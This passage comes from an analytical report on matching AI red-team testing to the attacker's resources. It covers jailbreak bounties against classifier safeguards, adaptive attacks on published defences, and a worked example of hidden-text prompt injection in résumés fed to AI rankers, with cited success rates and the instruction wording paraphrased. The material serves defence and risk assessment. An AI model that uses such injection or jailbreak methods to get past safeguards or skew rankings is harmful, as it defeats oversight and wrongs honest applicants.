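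The table also does not establish that the second version is stronger than the first. The rate of discovery fell by more than half, but the second rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both versions were equally strong, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities came from the second version. The longer search for a universal jailbreak also suggests that the second version is stronger, but it is a single case.

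The third version did better, since no participant got all eight answers at close to full detail. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A provider that had only the bounty's results might have concluded that no such attack existed. The experts had more skill and better tools than most participants, and their success sets an upper limit on the effort such an attack requires.

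Cunningham and colleagues then built a fourth version, which flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. By their measures, it was the most robust version they tested. Taken alone, though, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a rate of up to one per 570 hours. That minimum average time per jailbreak is lower than the 2025 prototype's only because the testers spent less time on the fourth version.

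A successful jailbreak may also be less useful to the attacker than it seems, because it can make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues used two of the attacks on a benchmark of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They warn that the wide gap between the two suggests attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

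The same issue affects anyone who needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues model a weapon project as a series of steps. They assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and otherwise gets partial information. If the project has ten steps and all of them need a detailed answer, he succeeds only 0.6% of the time. This treats the steps as independent and gives him one try at each. With two tries at each step and the same chance on each try, he would succeed 17% of the time.

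Anthropic sells the models it tested, and its own staff designed the contests and scored most of the results. In its favour, it published the breaks by outside experts, which it could have left out.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic's participants attacked a live system and could adjust to what they saw. Many researchers test their proposed defences only against a fixed list of known attacks, or against automated searches not designed to beat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who studied each defence first. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks tuned to each defence and run with plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study also included a competition with over 500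 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which human attackers beat every defence they faced.

These attackers knew how each defence worked and could retry without limit. Someone attacking a commercial product might know less and lose their account, which would raise the cost. But the original tests had still overstated the minimum cost of an attack. A provider should therefore give little weight to a defence's score on a fixed list of attacks, unless it expects attackers to use only that list.

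The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its experts need to get past safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

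To compare these results with RAND's tiers, the table prices the successful testers' time at the professional rate of $200 an hour.

| Protection | Time to a universal jailbreak | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model tested by the UK AI Security Institute | 10 minutes | $33 |
| Later model tested by the UK AI Security Institute | 7 hours | $1,400 |
| Anthropic's separate checks on questions and answers | 27 hours | $5,400 |
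| Anthropic's single check on the whole exchange | 100 hours | $20,000 |

The last figure exceeds the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker, RAND's lone professional. But an attacker who does the work himself pays no wages. The 100 hours amount to two and a half weeks of full-time work, and an OC2 attacker has several weeks. He therefore has enough time to defeat every protection in the table, though he may not have the skill. A provider should separately compare the time, money and skill an attack requires with what an attacker in that tier has, because a single dollar total can exceed his budget even when he has enough of each.

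The table also includes only the times of people who succeeded. If one person finds a jailbreak in 100 hours, and nine others with the same skills each spend 100 hours on the same system and fail, the jailbreak took 1,000 hours to find. A criminal deciding whether to try should expect to spend something like 1,000 hours, which may deter him. The 100 hours matter more to a provider that wants to know whether anyone will get through, because many people are trying to jailbreak a chat model at once.

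### How the set-up affects the result

The organiser of a test decides how long it lasts, what the testers earn and what they may do. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed could be as short as thirty minutes, and one paid its testers only $38 for a short session. One exercise limited each message to 30 words, and one widely used automated method stops after 20 queries. A real attacker would ignore all of these limits. If a jailbreak takes 27 hours to find, a thirty-minute session will almost certainly miss it, and the failure to find it will reflect the short session rather than the strength of the model.

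The instructions can matter just as much. In Feffer and colleagues' simulations, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were to look for physical harm in general. The rate fell to 5.1% when the instructions specified loss of life, apparently because more explicit requests triggered the model's refusals.

Suppose two providers each make 20 independent attempts on this model, the first using the general instructions and the second using the narrower ones. All 20 attempts would fail about 5% of the time for the first provider and about 35% of the time for the second, so the second is about seven times as likely to announce a clean result for the same model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the instructions testers were given, and that an exercise cannot certify that a model is free of harms testers were never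 asked to look for.

The simulations did not vary time, pay or access, so they cannot show how many more weaknesses an extra day or an extra $1,000 would uncover. But success rates rose overall when a frontier model replaced the small attacking model, as one would expect if the attacker's strength matters. This is another reason not to treat the result of a weak test as a lower bound on the cost of an attack.

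### Tests that imitate a real attacker

To find out what resources a particular attacker would need, testers should behave like that attacker. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams seldom do. Cybersecurity teams describe the goals, resources and usual methods of specific groups and then imitate them, as financial regulation already requires some firms to do. AI teams often don't define the attacker. They concentrate on the model, overlook easier ways to achieve the same goal, and compete for small gains in success rate without asking what harm would follow.

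An attacker may have an easier route than the one tested, such as a web search. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours but the same information is freely available online, the 100 hours don't measure how hard the information is to get. Similarly, if extracting a model's weights through a software flaw would cost $500,000, but an employee would copy them for $50,000, the attack costs at most $50,000. A test of only one route can lower the upper bound on the cost of an attack, but it cannot establish a lower bound for the whole system.

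In the position paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI teams write a specific threat model, keep to it, and update their profiles of attackers as new intelligence comes in. The paper's evidence about AI teams comes from published work, much of it by researchers looking for new kinds of attack. Researchers may reasonably try attacks that no criminal has thought of yet, but a provider that intends to exclude certain attackers has less excuse for doing so, because it needs to know what the others can do.

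Gekker and colleagues found in July 2026 that no common specification exists for elite red-teaming of AI companies, so a company cannot simply order a standard test for the tier of attacker it has in mind. It can also give its testers too little time or forbid the most effective methods, and still announce that it has passed an elite test. Commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 operations, although often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 operation by a leading state.

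Gekker and colleagues want the specification for a test to state how many person-years of expert work it requires, its budget, and which aggressive methods the team may use, such as running malicious code or deceiving employees. They also want it to set deadlines for fixing what the team finds and to require another test afterwards. They address the theft of weights and know-how and the sabotage of a company's computing, so their proposals would need some adaptation for jailbreaks.

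Irregular, the lead organisation, has a declared commercial interest in such specifications and also helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the paper's priorities. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this conflict of interest in mind. The claim that companies should buy longer and more expensive tests deserves more caution than the claim that no specification exists, which is easy to check and depends little on who makes it.

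Gekker and colleagues suggest giving testers a head start when the likely attacker is one no company can afford to imitate. A state, for example, might spend years and a fortune getting into a developer's network. The developer can instead give its testers an employee's password, or the access that an unknown software flaw would provide, and see how far they get. This shows how much protection is left once an attacker is in, though not what it costs to get in.

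### Matching the test to the attacker

A workable rule for each kind of attack is to take the strongest tier of attacker the provider claims to withstand and give the testers at least what an attacker in that tier would have. Where this is too expensive, the provider can give the testers extra access in place of some of the time and money. The table applies the rule to RAND's tiers.

| Tier | Team | Access | Time | Pay |
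|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Many people without specialist skills, working separately with current AI tools | Whatever a customer or applicant can get | Several days each | A fee, plus a small prize for success |
| OC2 | Several experienced professionals, working separately | The same, plus a description of the defences | Several weeks each | A professional rate, plus a prize |
| OC3 | About ten specialists with different skills, and a separate test by someone with an employee's access | Design documents, and any access that the attacker could buy | Several months, or less with a head start | A contract, with bonuses for serious findings |
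| OC4 and OC5 | The best specialists available, with government help if possible | A starting point inside the network | Repeated tests over years | Long-term contracts |

The lower tiers need more separate testers because they include more attackers, who will not all think alike. A prize suits these tiers because it attracts many people with different ideas. For OC3 and above, few teams would risk months of unpaid work on a small chance of winning, so the provider has to pay for their time. If the provider still relies on a prize, the prize should be larger than the cost of a serious attempt divided by the chance of success, because a smaller prize that goes unclaimed is no evidence that the system is strong.

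Before the test begins, a provider should decide how many attempts it needs, since otherwise it can stop whenever the results look good. If a tester succeeds with no more resources than the chosen attacker would have, the provider has not met its standard. It has to fix the weakness and test again, or withdraw the claim to withstand that tier of attacker. If a tester needed much more than that attacker has, the provider can record the weakness as a residual risk and carry on.

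When every attempt fails, the provider can multiply the highest chance of success still possible by the number of attackers it expects and the harm each success would do. After 300 independent failures, that chance is about 1%, so 1,000 expected attackers could have up to ten successes. If the attackers are applicants cheating the résumé ranker and each success does EUR 500 of harm, the total harm is at most EUR 5,000. Another round of testing costing EUR 50,000 could not prevent more harm than that, even if it found every remaining weakness. Because the round costs ten times its greatest possible benefit, the provider has a good case for stopping, even under the stricter British standard of gross disproportion.

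If the attackers are trying to get help with a weapon from a frontier chat model, and each success could cause EUR 10 million of harm, the same 300 failures leave a possible loss of EUR 100 million. The developer can't justify stopping there, but it also can't keep testing until the possible loss is small enough, so it has to make each attack harder or reduce the number of attempts. On the newer versions of Anthropic's filters, testers sent more than 100,000 queries for every high-risk vulnerability they found. A developer that closes accounts after repeated blocked requests would force an attacker to keep opening new ones. Its testers should work under the same restriction to measure how much it adds to the cost of an attack.

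## The argument for scaling tests to the attacker, premise by premise

Even with well-designed tests, a provider has to decide when it has done enough testing, and other fields face the same decision. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, writes that if nobody is going to attack a weapon system effectively from cyberspace, little effort should go into protecting it there, and the money should go to performance or to defence against other threats.

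For the provider of an AI system, the argument has five premises:

1. Attackers respond to gain and cost.
2. The provider can estimate both.
3. Tests matched to the strongest attacker the provider intends to withstand show that an attack does not pay.
4. The harm that excluded attackers could do is acceptable.
5. The estimates hold until the next review.

### Attackers respond to gain and cost

Some attackers want revenge, attention or a political result, and would go ahead even if they lost money by it. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagines a member of the Irish Republican Army who wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can search for weaknesses for only 1,000 hours a year. The software has a million bugs, and each would turn up about once in a billion hours of testing, so he finds about one a year. The army's tester has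 the benefit of 10 million hours of testing and finds about 10,000 bugs in the same year, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from his own inputs. Either way, the army will probably miss it.)

A criminal who values his time at EUR 50 an hour would want at least EUR 50,000 for that year's work. The political attacker wants only the list, so the profit condition cannot rule him out.

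But he still responds to the resources an attack takes. Anderson notes that if only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs 100 volunteers to find one in a year, or has to trade information with other groups. The defender can also change the odds by finding a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs, or by making the critical part of the system small enough to search completely. These measures work whatever the attacker wants. A weaker premise is therefore safer: thieves and cheats respond to both the gain from an attack and the resources it takes, and people with other motives respond at least to the resources.

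### The provider can estimate the gain and the cost

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Herley used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who believes that longer passwords are necessary can still answer that he has just been lucky so far.

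Estimates of an attacker's gain have the same problem. If a provider estimates that nobody would spend more than EUR 1,000 on attacking its product, a critic can always bring up a "sufficiently motivated attacker". Herley considers this condition too elastic for anyone to show that it has been met. Controls therefore accumulate, because newly discovered attacks give providers reasons to add them and no observation gives a reason to remove one.

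Herley argues that nobody can refute the claim that a control is necessary, which weakens the critic's case more than the provider's. The provider claims that its existing controls are sufficient, and one successful attack by someone it meant to withstand would refute that. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends treating all security claims as refutable and revising them whenever someone finds a counterexample.

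To benefit from this, the provider has to state in advance what would prove it wrong. For example, it could predict that in the next twelve months, fewer than 2% of résumés will contain hidden text, and none of it will change a ranking. If somebody checks, that prediction could turn out to be false, whereas "applicants are unlikely to cheat" is too vague to disprove.

The estimates are also hard to combine. Analysts often multiply the chance of an attack (threat) by the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the harm it would do (consequence). The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, finds that the literature still defines risk this way. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the formula ignores correlations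 between them, and that the resulting scores cannot show a defender how best to divide its budget.

An invented example shows why the correlations matter. Suppose updates leave a chat product weak for half the weeks of the year. Attacks succeed 20% of the time in those weeks and never in the others, so the average vulnerability is 10%. If attackers try in half of all weeks, the formula predicts a successful attack in 5% of weeks. But if they watch for updates and attack only in the weak weeks, they succeed in 10% of weeks. The formula's estimate is half the actual risk, even though both averages are correct.

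Attackers may also react to the estimates. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. He chooses the third, so his knowledge of the ranking makes it wrong.

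Even a secret estimate can mislead the defender if the attacker learns more before he acts. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and either could kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. Defending lightly against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, while defending heavily against B, which looks like the better plan for him, saves 540,000. The heavy defense saves fewer because he switches to A when he learns that B won't work. A business that buys the résumé ranker and tests wording on it before selling that wording has the same advantage as this attacker.

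These objections are good reasons not to rely on a single number, but estimates are still useful. Brown and Cox recommend working with a range of attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the best worst case. Cox recommends predicting how the attacker would respond to each defence. For the résumé ranker, this can be quick. If the provider blocks white text, applicants will try the file's metadata. If it blocks everything a recruiter cannot see, they have to make their false claims where an employer can see and check them. Herley himself accepts that probabilities are very useful in practice if the analyst assumes realistic limits on what attackers know and can afford.

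### Matched tests show that an attack does not pay

A test can show that an attack would cost more to develop than the product is worth to an attacker, but an attacker may already have developed it for another target. Suppose a criminal spends EUR 50,000 on a prompt injection against a bank's AI assistant, which can move money, and recovers the cost there. He can then adapt it to a small shop's assistant for EUR 20 and get EUR 100 in discounts. If the shop had given its testers EUR 1,000 and they had found nothing, it would be wrong to conclude that an attack must cost him more than EUR 1,000.

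The résumé experiments by Baxi and colleagues show that an attack can work with little adaptation. The researchers tested two sentences, with the same wording, on models from two companies. In each round, a model ranked ten equally qualified applicants, one of whom had a test sentence in his résumé. An instruction to classify him as superior to all other candidates improved his rank in 85% of rounds on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 60% on GPT-4o-mini. A milder sentence, calling him exceptionally well qualified, improved it in 86% of rounds on DeepSeek-V3.2 but 7% on GPT-4o-mini. An attack that works on one product may therefore fail on another, but trying it takes almost no effort.

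A provider can meet much of this objection by giving its testers existing attacks, including those developed for more valuable targets. The testers then spend their budget on adapting them, which is the cost that matters to someone attacking a low-value target. Unpublished attacks are harder to allow for. Their owners have some reason to save them for valuable targets, because each use risks exposing the method, but that reason disappears once they start selling it.

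### The harm from excluded attackers is acceptable

Whether the harm is acceptable depends on who is judging. The provider saves money by estimating the harm as low, and much of it may fall on outsiders. Anderson's best example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

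Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor pays for the evaluation and can look for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and didn't find the system satisfactory in any of them. These cases are 25 years old and aren't a fair sample of all evaluations, but the vendor has a clear incentive to choose a lenient evaluator.

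Whether a provider may stop testing can depend on its estimate of the harm from each successful attack. In the earlier example, a EUR 50,000 round of testing was not worthwhile because at most ten applicants could succeed, each causing EUR 500 of harm. But the provider chose the EUR 500 figure. If losing an interview to a cheat costs another applicant EUR 10,000 on average, the possible harm is EUR 100,000, and skipping the test is harder to justify.

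The provider can reduce this problem by publishing the figure at which its decision would change, which here is EUR 5,000 per success, the point where the possible harm equals the cost of the test. A reader who doesn't trust the provider's estimate of EUR 500 can still judge whether the true figure is close to EUR 5,000. It also helps if somebody who doesn't depend on the product's sales checks the estimate, ideally with advice from the people who would suffer the harm. If the provider has to compensate those people, as the US banks did, it has a financial reason to get the number right.

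### The estimates hold until the next review

An attack that doesn't pay on the day of release may pay a few months later, because AI and shared methods can make it cheaper. If the cost halves every h months, an attack that costs C and is worth G to the attacker starts to pay after

h × log₂(C/G) months.

If an attack costs EUR 16,000, gains the attacker EUR 2,000 and halves in cost every four months, it breaks even after 12 months. A provider that reviews its estimates once a year would finish its first review just as the attack became profitable. These figures are invented, and costs can also rise. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute took about 40 times as long to jailbreak the newer of the two models it compared. But the newer model had better protection, which an old product doesn't get if nobody updates it.

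The number of attackers changes too. From 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text in the longer of the two collections that Zhang and colleagues studied. The share jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection the fall, but they did not test either explanation. In their other collection, the share also fell, but the number of manipulated résumés kept growing because hireEZ received more résumés. A provider that tracked only the share would have missed the increase.

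Even the gain from an attack can shrink as more people use it. Baxi and colleagues found that hidden self-promotion stopped working on DeepSeek-V3.2 once about 80% of applicants used it, because they were all competing for the same places. By then, honest applicants would be at a disadvantage.

Besides fixed review dates, the provider therefore needs a safety margin and review triggers, such as the publication of a working attack. An attack that costs eight times its gain breaks even only after its cost has halved three times. If it costs only 1.5 times the gain, one halving makes it profitable, and the provider should either add a control now or prepare one that it can switch on quickly. A review should also allow the provider to drop controls that turn out to be unnecessary, since they otherwise accumulate, as Herley warns.

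### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security specialists may object that scaling tests to the likely attacker breaks one of their oldest rules. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's version, "The enemy knows the system." The specialists may argue that a provider must therefore assume the worst about the attacker and cannot choose to prepare only for a weak one.

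The principle concerns only what the attacker knows. Under it, the designer should assume that the attacker has read the plans, but need not assume that he has EUR 1 billion or cares about the system at all. Knowledge should be treated differently from motive and money because one careless employee can reveal a design to every attacker in the world, and the company cannot make it secret again, but no leak could give a foreign intelligence service a reason to improve an applicant's ranking.

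A provider can therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still scale its tests to the attacker. It should assume that applicants know how the ranker works, then ask what an informed applicant could do with a home computer and a free evening. If it tests only with people who know nothing about the ranker, its result may no longer hold once someone publishes an online guide to beating it.

The principle also helps when attackers can read the provider's estimates. A scope exclusion should remain safe if it becomes public, so it should name attackers rather than methods. A provider can say on its website that it does not defend the ranking against foreign intelligence services without making an attack more likely, but saying that it does not check the metadata of PDF files would show attackers a weakness to exploit. Brown and Cox point out that publishing some information can even deter attacks,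 because an attacker who learns how strong the defences are may decide not to bother.

### Three hard cases

Attackers have little motive to target the scan triage model, but an attack could cause grave harm. Suppose that its provider puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.1% a year and the harm at EUR 5 million. The expected harm is then EUR 5,000 a year. Suppose also that storing a digital fingerprint of each image and logging every change would prevent the attack, at a cost of EUR 8,000 a year. On these numbers, the provider could argue that the control costs too much.

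But the 0.1% is little better than a guess. If the provider considers anything from 0.01% to 1% plausible, the expected harm ranges from EUR 500 to EUR 50,000. The control costs EUR 8,000 whatever the true chance is, while the expected loss without it could be more than six times as much. Brown and Cox's rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here means adding the control.

The same reasoning still allows the provider to leave out a EUR 200,000 exercise in which experts with full access to the model alter pixels, because the exercise would cost four times the most it could be expected to save. But the provider needs a reason for the top of its range, such as the number of employees who could alter images, because it could justify any control if it kept raising that figure to be safe.

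For products like this, it is better for the provider to keep a minimum set of controls in place, however unlikely an attack seems, than to do a calculation for each one. These controls are worth keeping because they are cheap compared with the harm they could prevent and work against more than one kind of attacker. Limiting who can change a scan, for example, would stop a vengeful employee, an extortionist with a stolen password, and some honest mistakes.

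A chat filter in an online game is almost the opposite case. Players constantly try to get swear words past it, for fun or to annoy each other. An attempt takes a few seconds and some always succeed, so no realistic amount of testing could show that attacks aren't worth the effort. The provider may still be right to stop testing, because the harm is slight. If players make 10,000 attempts a day, 5% get through, and each of those does 10 cents of harm, the total is EUR 50 a day, or about EUR 18,000 a year. A EUR 50,000 expert test that halved the number of successful attempts would take more than five years to pay for itself, and players would find new spellings long before then. A button for reporting messages and regular updates to the filter would probably do more good.

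This works only if the harm is slight no matter who beats the filter. If children play the game, the same filter may be all that stops an adult from asking a child for a phone number. He may use the same misspellings as a teenager trying to swear, but the harm is far greater. The provider should therefore separately test whether the filter blocks requests for contact details, against a patient adult rather than a bored player.

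The third case is a model that many products share. Suppose 200 companies each build a product on the same language model, a universal jailbreak would cost EUR 50,000 to develop, and breaking into each product is worth EUR 1,000 to an attacker. Each company can correctly conclude that nobody would develop the jailbreak to attack its product alone. But breaking into all 200 products is worth EUR 200,000, so an attacker has a good reason to develop the jailbreak and use it on all of them.

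Only the model's developer can see the whole sum, so it should test the model against an attacker who wants the EUR 200,000. Each product's provider should test what it has added, such as its instructions, tools and file reader. It should also ask the developer which attackers the model has withstood, and when. If it can't get an answer, it should assume that published attacks work and limit what they could achieve. For instance, if the résumé ranker accepts only a number from 0 to 100 from the model, a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions is useless there.

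### A worked example: the job-application tool

The résumé ranker shows how the whole argument might work in practice. Except where a source is named, the figures are invented.

Hiding text in a résumé costs an applicant EUR 5, mostly in time, and a better chance of an interview is worth EUR 300 to him. If nobody punishes failed attempts, the attack is worth trying when its chance of success is above 5/300, or about 1.7%. Baxi and colleagues measured far higher success rates, but they counted any rise in rank, and moving from eighth to seventh doesn't get an applicant an interview. If one rise in ten did, the instruction that worked 60% of the time on GPT-4o-mini would lead to an interview 6% of the time, which is still above the threshold. The milder sentence would lead to one only 0.7% of the time, which is too rare to justify the EUR 5.

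The provider could try to deter applicants from hiding text by rejecting anyone who appears to do it, but it would reject some innocent people. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand some résumés that hireEZ's cheaper detector had flagged and its more expensive one had not, and 40% were false alarms, typically caused by decorative text or by watermark fragments left by conversion software. Ignoring hidden text is fairer, and it makes hiding text useless.

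#### Many cheap tests

To show that an attack is unprofitable, the provider has to show that it succeeds less than 1.7% of the time. A specialist who charged EUR 1,000 a day and made one careful attempt a day would cost EUR 20,000 for 20 attempts. Even if all 20 failed, the chance of success could be as high as 14%, more than eight times the break-even point. The provider needs far more attempts, which can be simple because the likely attacker is an amateur.

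*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) combines four kinds of manipulation (hidden instructions, invisible keywords, invented experience, and text that changes the job's requirements) with four positions in the résumé, giving 16 combinations that testers can reuse. For a single combination, 179 failed attacks in a row would rule out a success chance above 1.7% at 95% confidence. But with 16 combinations, one with a higher success chance could easily pass by luck. Running 344 tests of each keeps the chance of any such false pass to about 5%. That makes 5,504 tests, which cost about EUR 220 at 4 cents each.

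Cheap tests also make the uncertainty about the applicant's gain less important. If a better chance of an interview were worth EUR 1,000, the attack would be profitable at any success rate above 0.5%. The provider would then need 1,151 failed attacks per combination, or 18,416 in total, which would cost about EUR 740. At that price, it has no good reason to rely on the lower estimate of the gain.

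The tests have to cover various jobs, fonts and file types. The provider should also separate the effect of the hidden text from chance, since a language model may rank the same résumé differently each time. The provider can first compare the text that reaches the model with and without the hidden passage. If the two are identical, the passage cannot have affected the ranking, and the provider doesn't have to run the model. A specialist can still spend a day or two thinking of new hiding places, which the provider then adds to the automated tests.

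#### Minimum controls

The most important control is to send the model only what a recruiter can see. The provider can also mark the résumé as material to judge and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. *ResumeShield* tested this separation on a simulated model that followed only commands outside the marked section, so the separation was almost certain to work. On its own, it reduced the share of effective attacks to zero, while filters without it left 16.7% effective, ten times the break-even point. Separation is less reliable with real models. It also does little about hidden keywords, the most common trick in the hireEZ résumés, because the model reads them as ordinary qualifications.

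In *ResumeShield*, only attacks in visible text escaped detection. An applicant who wants to avoid the filter may therefore have to put the attack where the recruiter can see it. Baxi and colleagues suggest checking applicants near the cut-off more carefully, since a small change in rank matters most there.

#### The written justification

A one-page version might read as follows. The test results are invented too.

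| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Product and use | Résumé ranker, version 2. It scores applicants for office jobs, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. |
| Attackers considered | Applicants with a home computer and full knowledge of how the ranker works. Businesses that sell them wording, with up to EUR 10,000 and several weeks (OC2). |
| Gain and cost | Hiding text costs an applicant EUR 5. A better chance of an interview is worth EUR 300 to him, and at most EUR 1,000. The attack pays above a success chance of 1.7%, or 0.5% at the higher value. |
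| Minimum controls | The model receives only visible text, marked as material to judge. It can return only a score. A recruiter checks applicants near the cut-off. The system logs hidden text but rejects nobody for it. |
| Tests | 18,416 files in 16 combinations, including all published methods. A specialist spent several weeks as a seller of wording and found one new hiding place. The provider closed it and repeated every test. No hidden passage then reached the model. |
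| Scope exclusions | State-backed groups (OC4 and OC5), which have nothing to gain from a changed ranking. This does not cover theft of applicants' data, which has its own written justification. |
| Residual risk | With 1,000 attackers a year, up to five successes. At EUR 500 each, other applicants and employers would suffer up to EUR 2,500 of harm. Another round of testing would cost EUR 10,000, so its cost would equal the possible harm at EUR 2,000 per success. Employers remain responsible for checking visible claims. |
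| What would prove this wrong | An applicant or a seller of wording changes a ranking with hidden text. |
| Review triggers | Hidden text appears in more than 2% of résumés in any month. Somebody publishes or sells a working method. The provider changes the model or the file reader. An employer lets the ranker reject people without a recruiter. A much more capable AI model becomes widely available. Otherwise, twelve months after release. |
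| Responsibility | The head of security signs. A reviewer outside the sales department checks the harm estimate after consulting applicants. |

The 2% trigger is just above the normal range in hireEZ's more recent collection, where the monthly share of manipulated résumés ranged from 0.8% to 1.6%. A much lower trigger would reopen the justification every few months for no reason, and a much higher one might miss a real change. The trigger also depends on the log of hidden text, so the provider would lose it by dropping the log to save money. Someone has to read the log every month and have the authority to start a review.

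## What the rules ask providers to justify in writing

The EU's AI Act requires the résumé ranker's provider to record most of the information in the one-page justification above, but across several documents. No law requires a one-page version, and the Act leaves open how far the provider may rely on assumptions about who would attack. Frontier developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must be more explicit, naming the attackers they protect against and stating the conditions under which their reasoning would fail.

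### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

*Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, gives the full text of Article 15(5), the cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems. Such a system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions that protect it must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or misleading inputs, as well as confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

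Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret it but impose no duties. Recital 76 repeats that security should be appropriate to the risks, and adds that providers should consider the computers and networks the AI system runs on. Recital 74 refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a provider with weaker protection than comparable products needs a good reason.

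Article 15 is worded more strictly for accidents than for attacks. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. If a new X-ray machine causes the triage model to make errors, the provider may have to show that it did everything possible to prevent them, whereas if an extortionist alters the scans, the provider has to show that its protection was appropriate.

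Article 15 does not mention adversarial testing. The duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, under which the provider has to

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
2. estimate them for the intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. adopt measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable
4. test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand.

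Foreseeable misuse can result from interaction with other AI systems, so it could include an applicant's AI agent hiding text in his résumé. The fourth step also bars a provider from running its tests first and then choosing a threshold the product already meets.

Lawmakers dropped the original duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", but Article 9 still requires the provider to reduce them through design as far as is "technically feasible". This is hard to reconcile with Teichmann's view that a provider may stop once the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to their benefit, because those measures may still be technically feasible.

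The provider must complete its technical documentation before release, keep it up to date and store it for ten years. The table shows which parts of the ranker's justification the Act requires.

| Entry in the ranker's justification | Nearest requirement in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Product and use | General description of the system |
| Attackers considered, gain and cost | None by name, though they affect the estimate of risk |
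| Minimum controls | Description of the cybersecurity measures |
| Tests | Methods, logs, and dated and signed reports |
| Scope exclusions | None by name |
| Residual risk | Judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| What would prove this wrong | None by name |
| Review triggers | Plan for monitoring the product after release |
| Responsibility | Signatures on test reports, and the quality management system |

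A provider could therefore complete every required document without naming an attacker. That would be unwise, because nobody can judge whether protection is appropriate to the circumstances without knowing whom it should stop. The provider must also state in the instructions for use what level of cybersecurity it tested and which foreseeable circumstances could affect that level. The instructions would be a sensible place to tell employers about scope exclusions.

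### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union set different deadlines for the two example products. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

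Products on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Once one unit has been sold, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. If the ranker's provider lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the underlying language model would probably end the exemption, and few providers could put off that change for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were exempt, which could affect a triage model made for public hospitals.

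The triage model's provider may also end up with fewer duties. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not also apply. The exemption must not reduce overall protection.

Some providers can meet the cybersecurity duty through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the provider's declaration of conformity covers them. The risk assessment should still consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and fundamental rights. The Act does not cover medical devices, so the triage model's provider cannot use this route if the model counts as one.

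### Whether the attacker's motive counts

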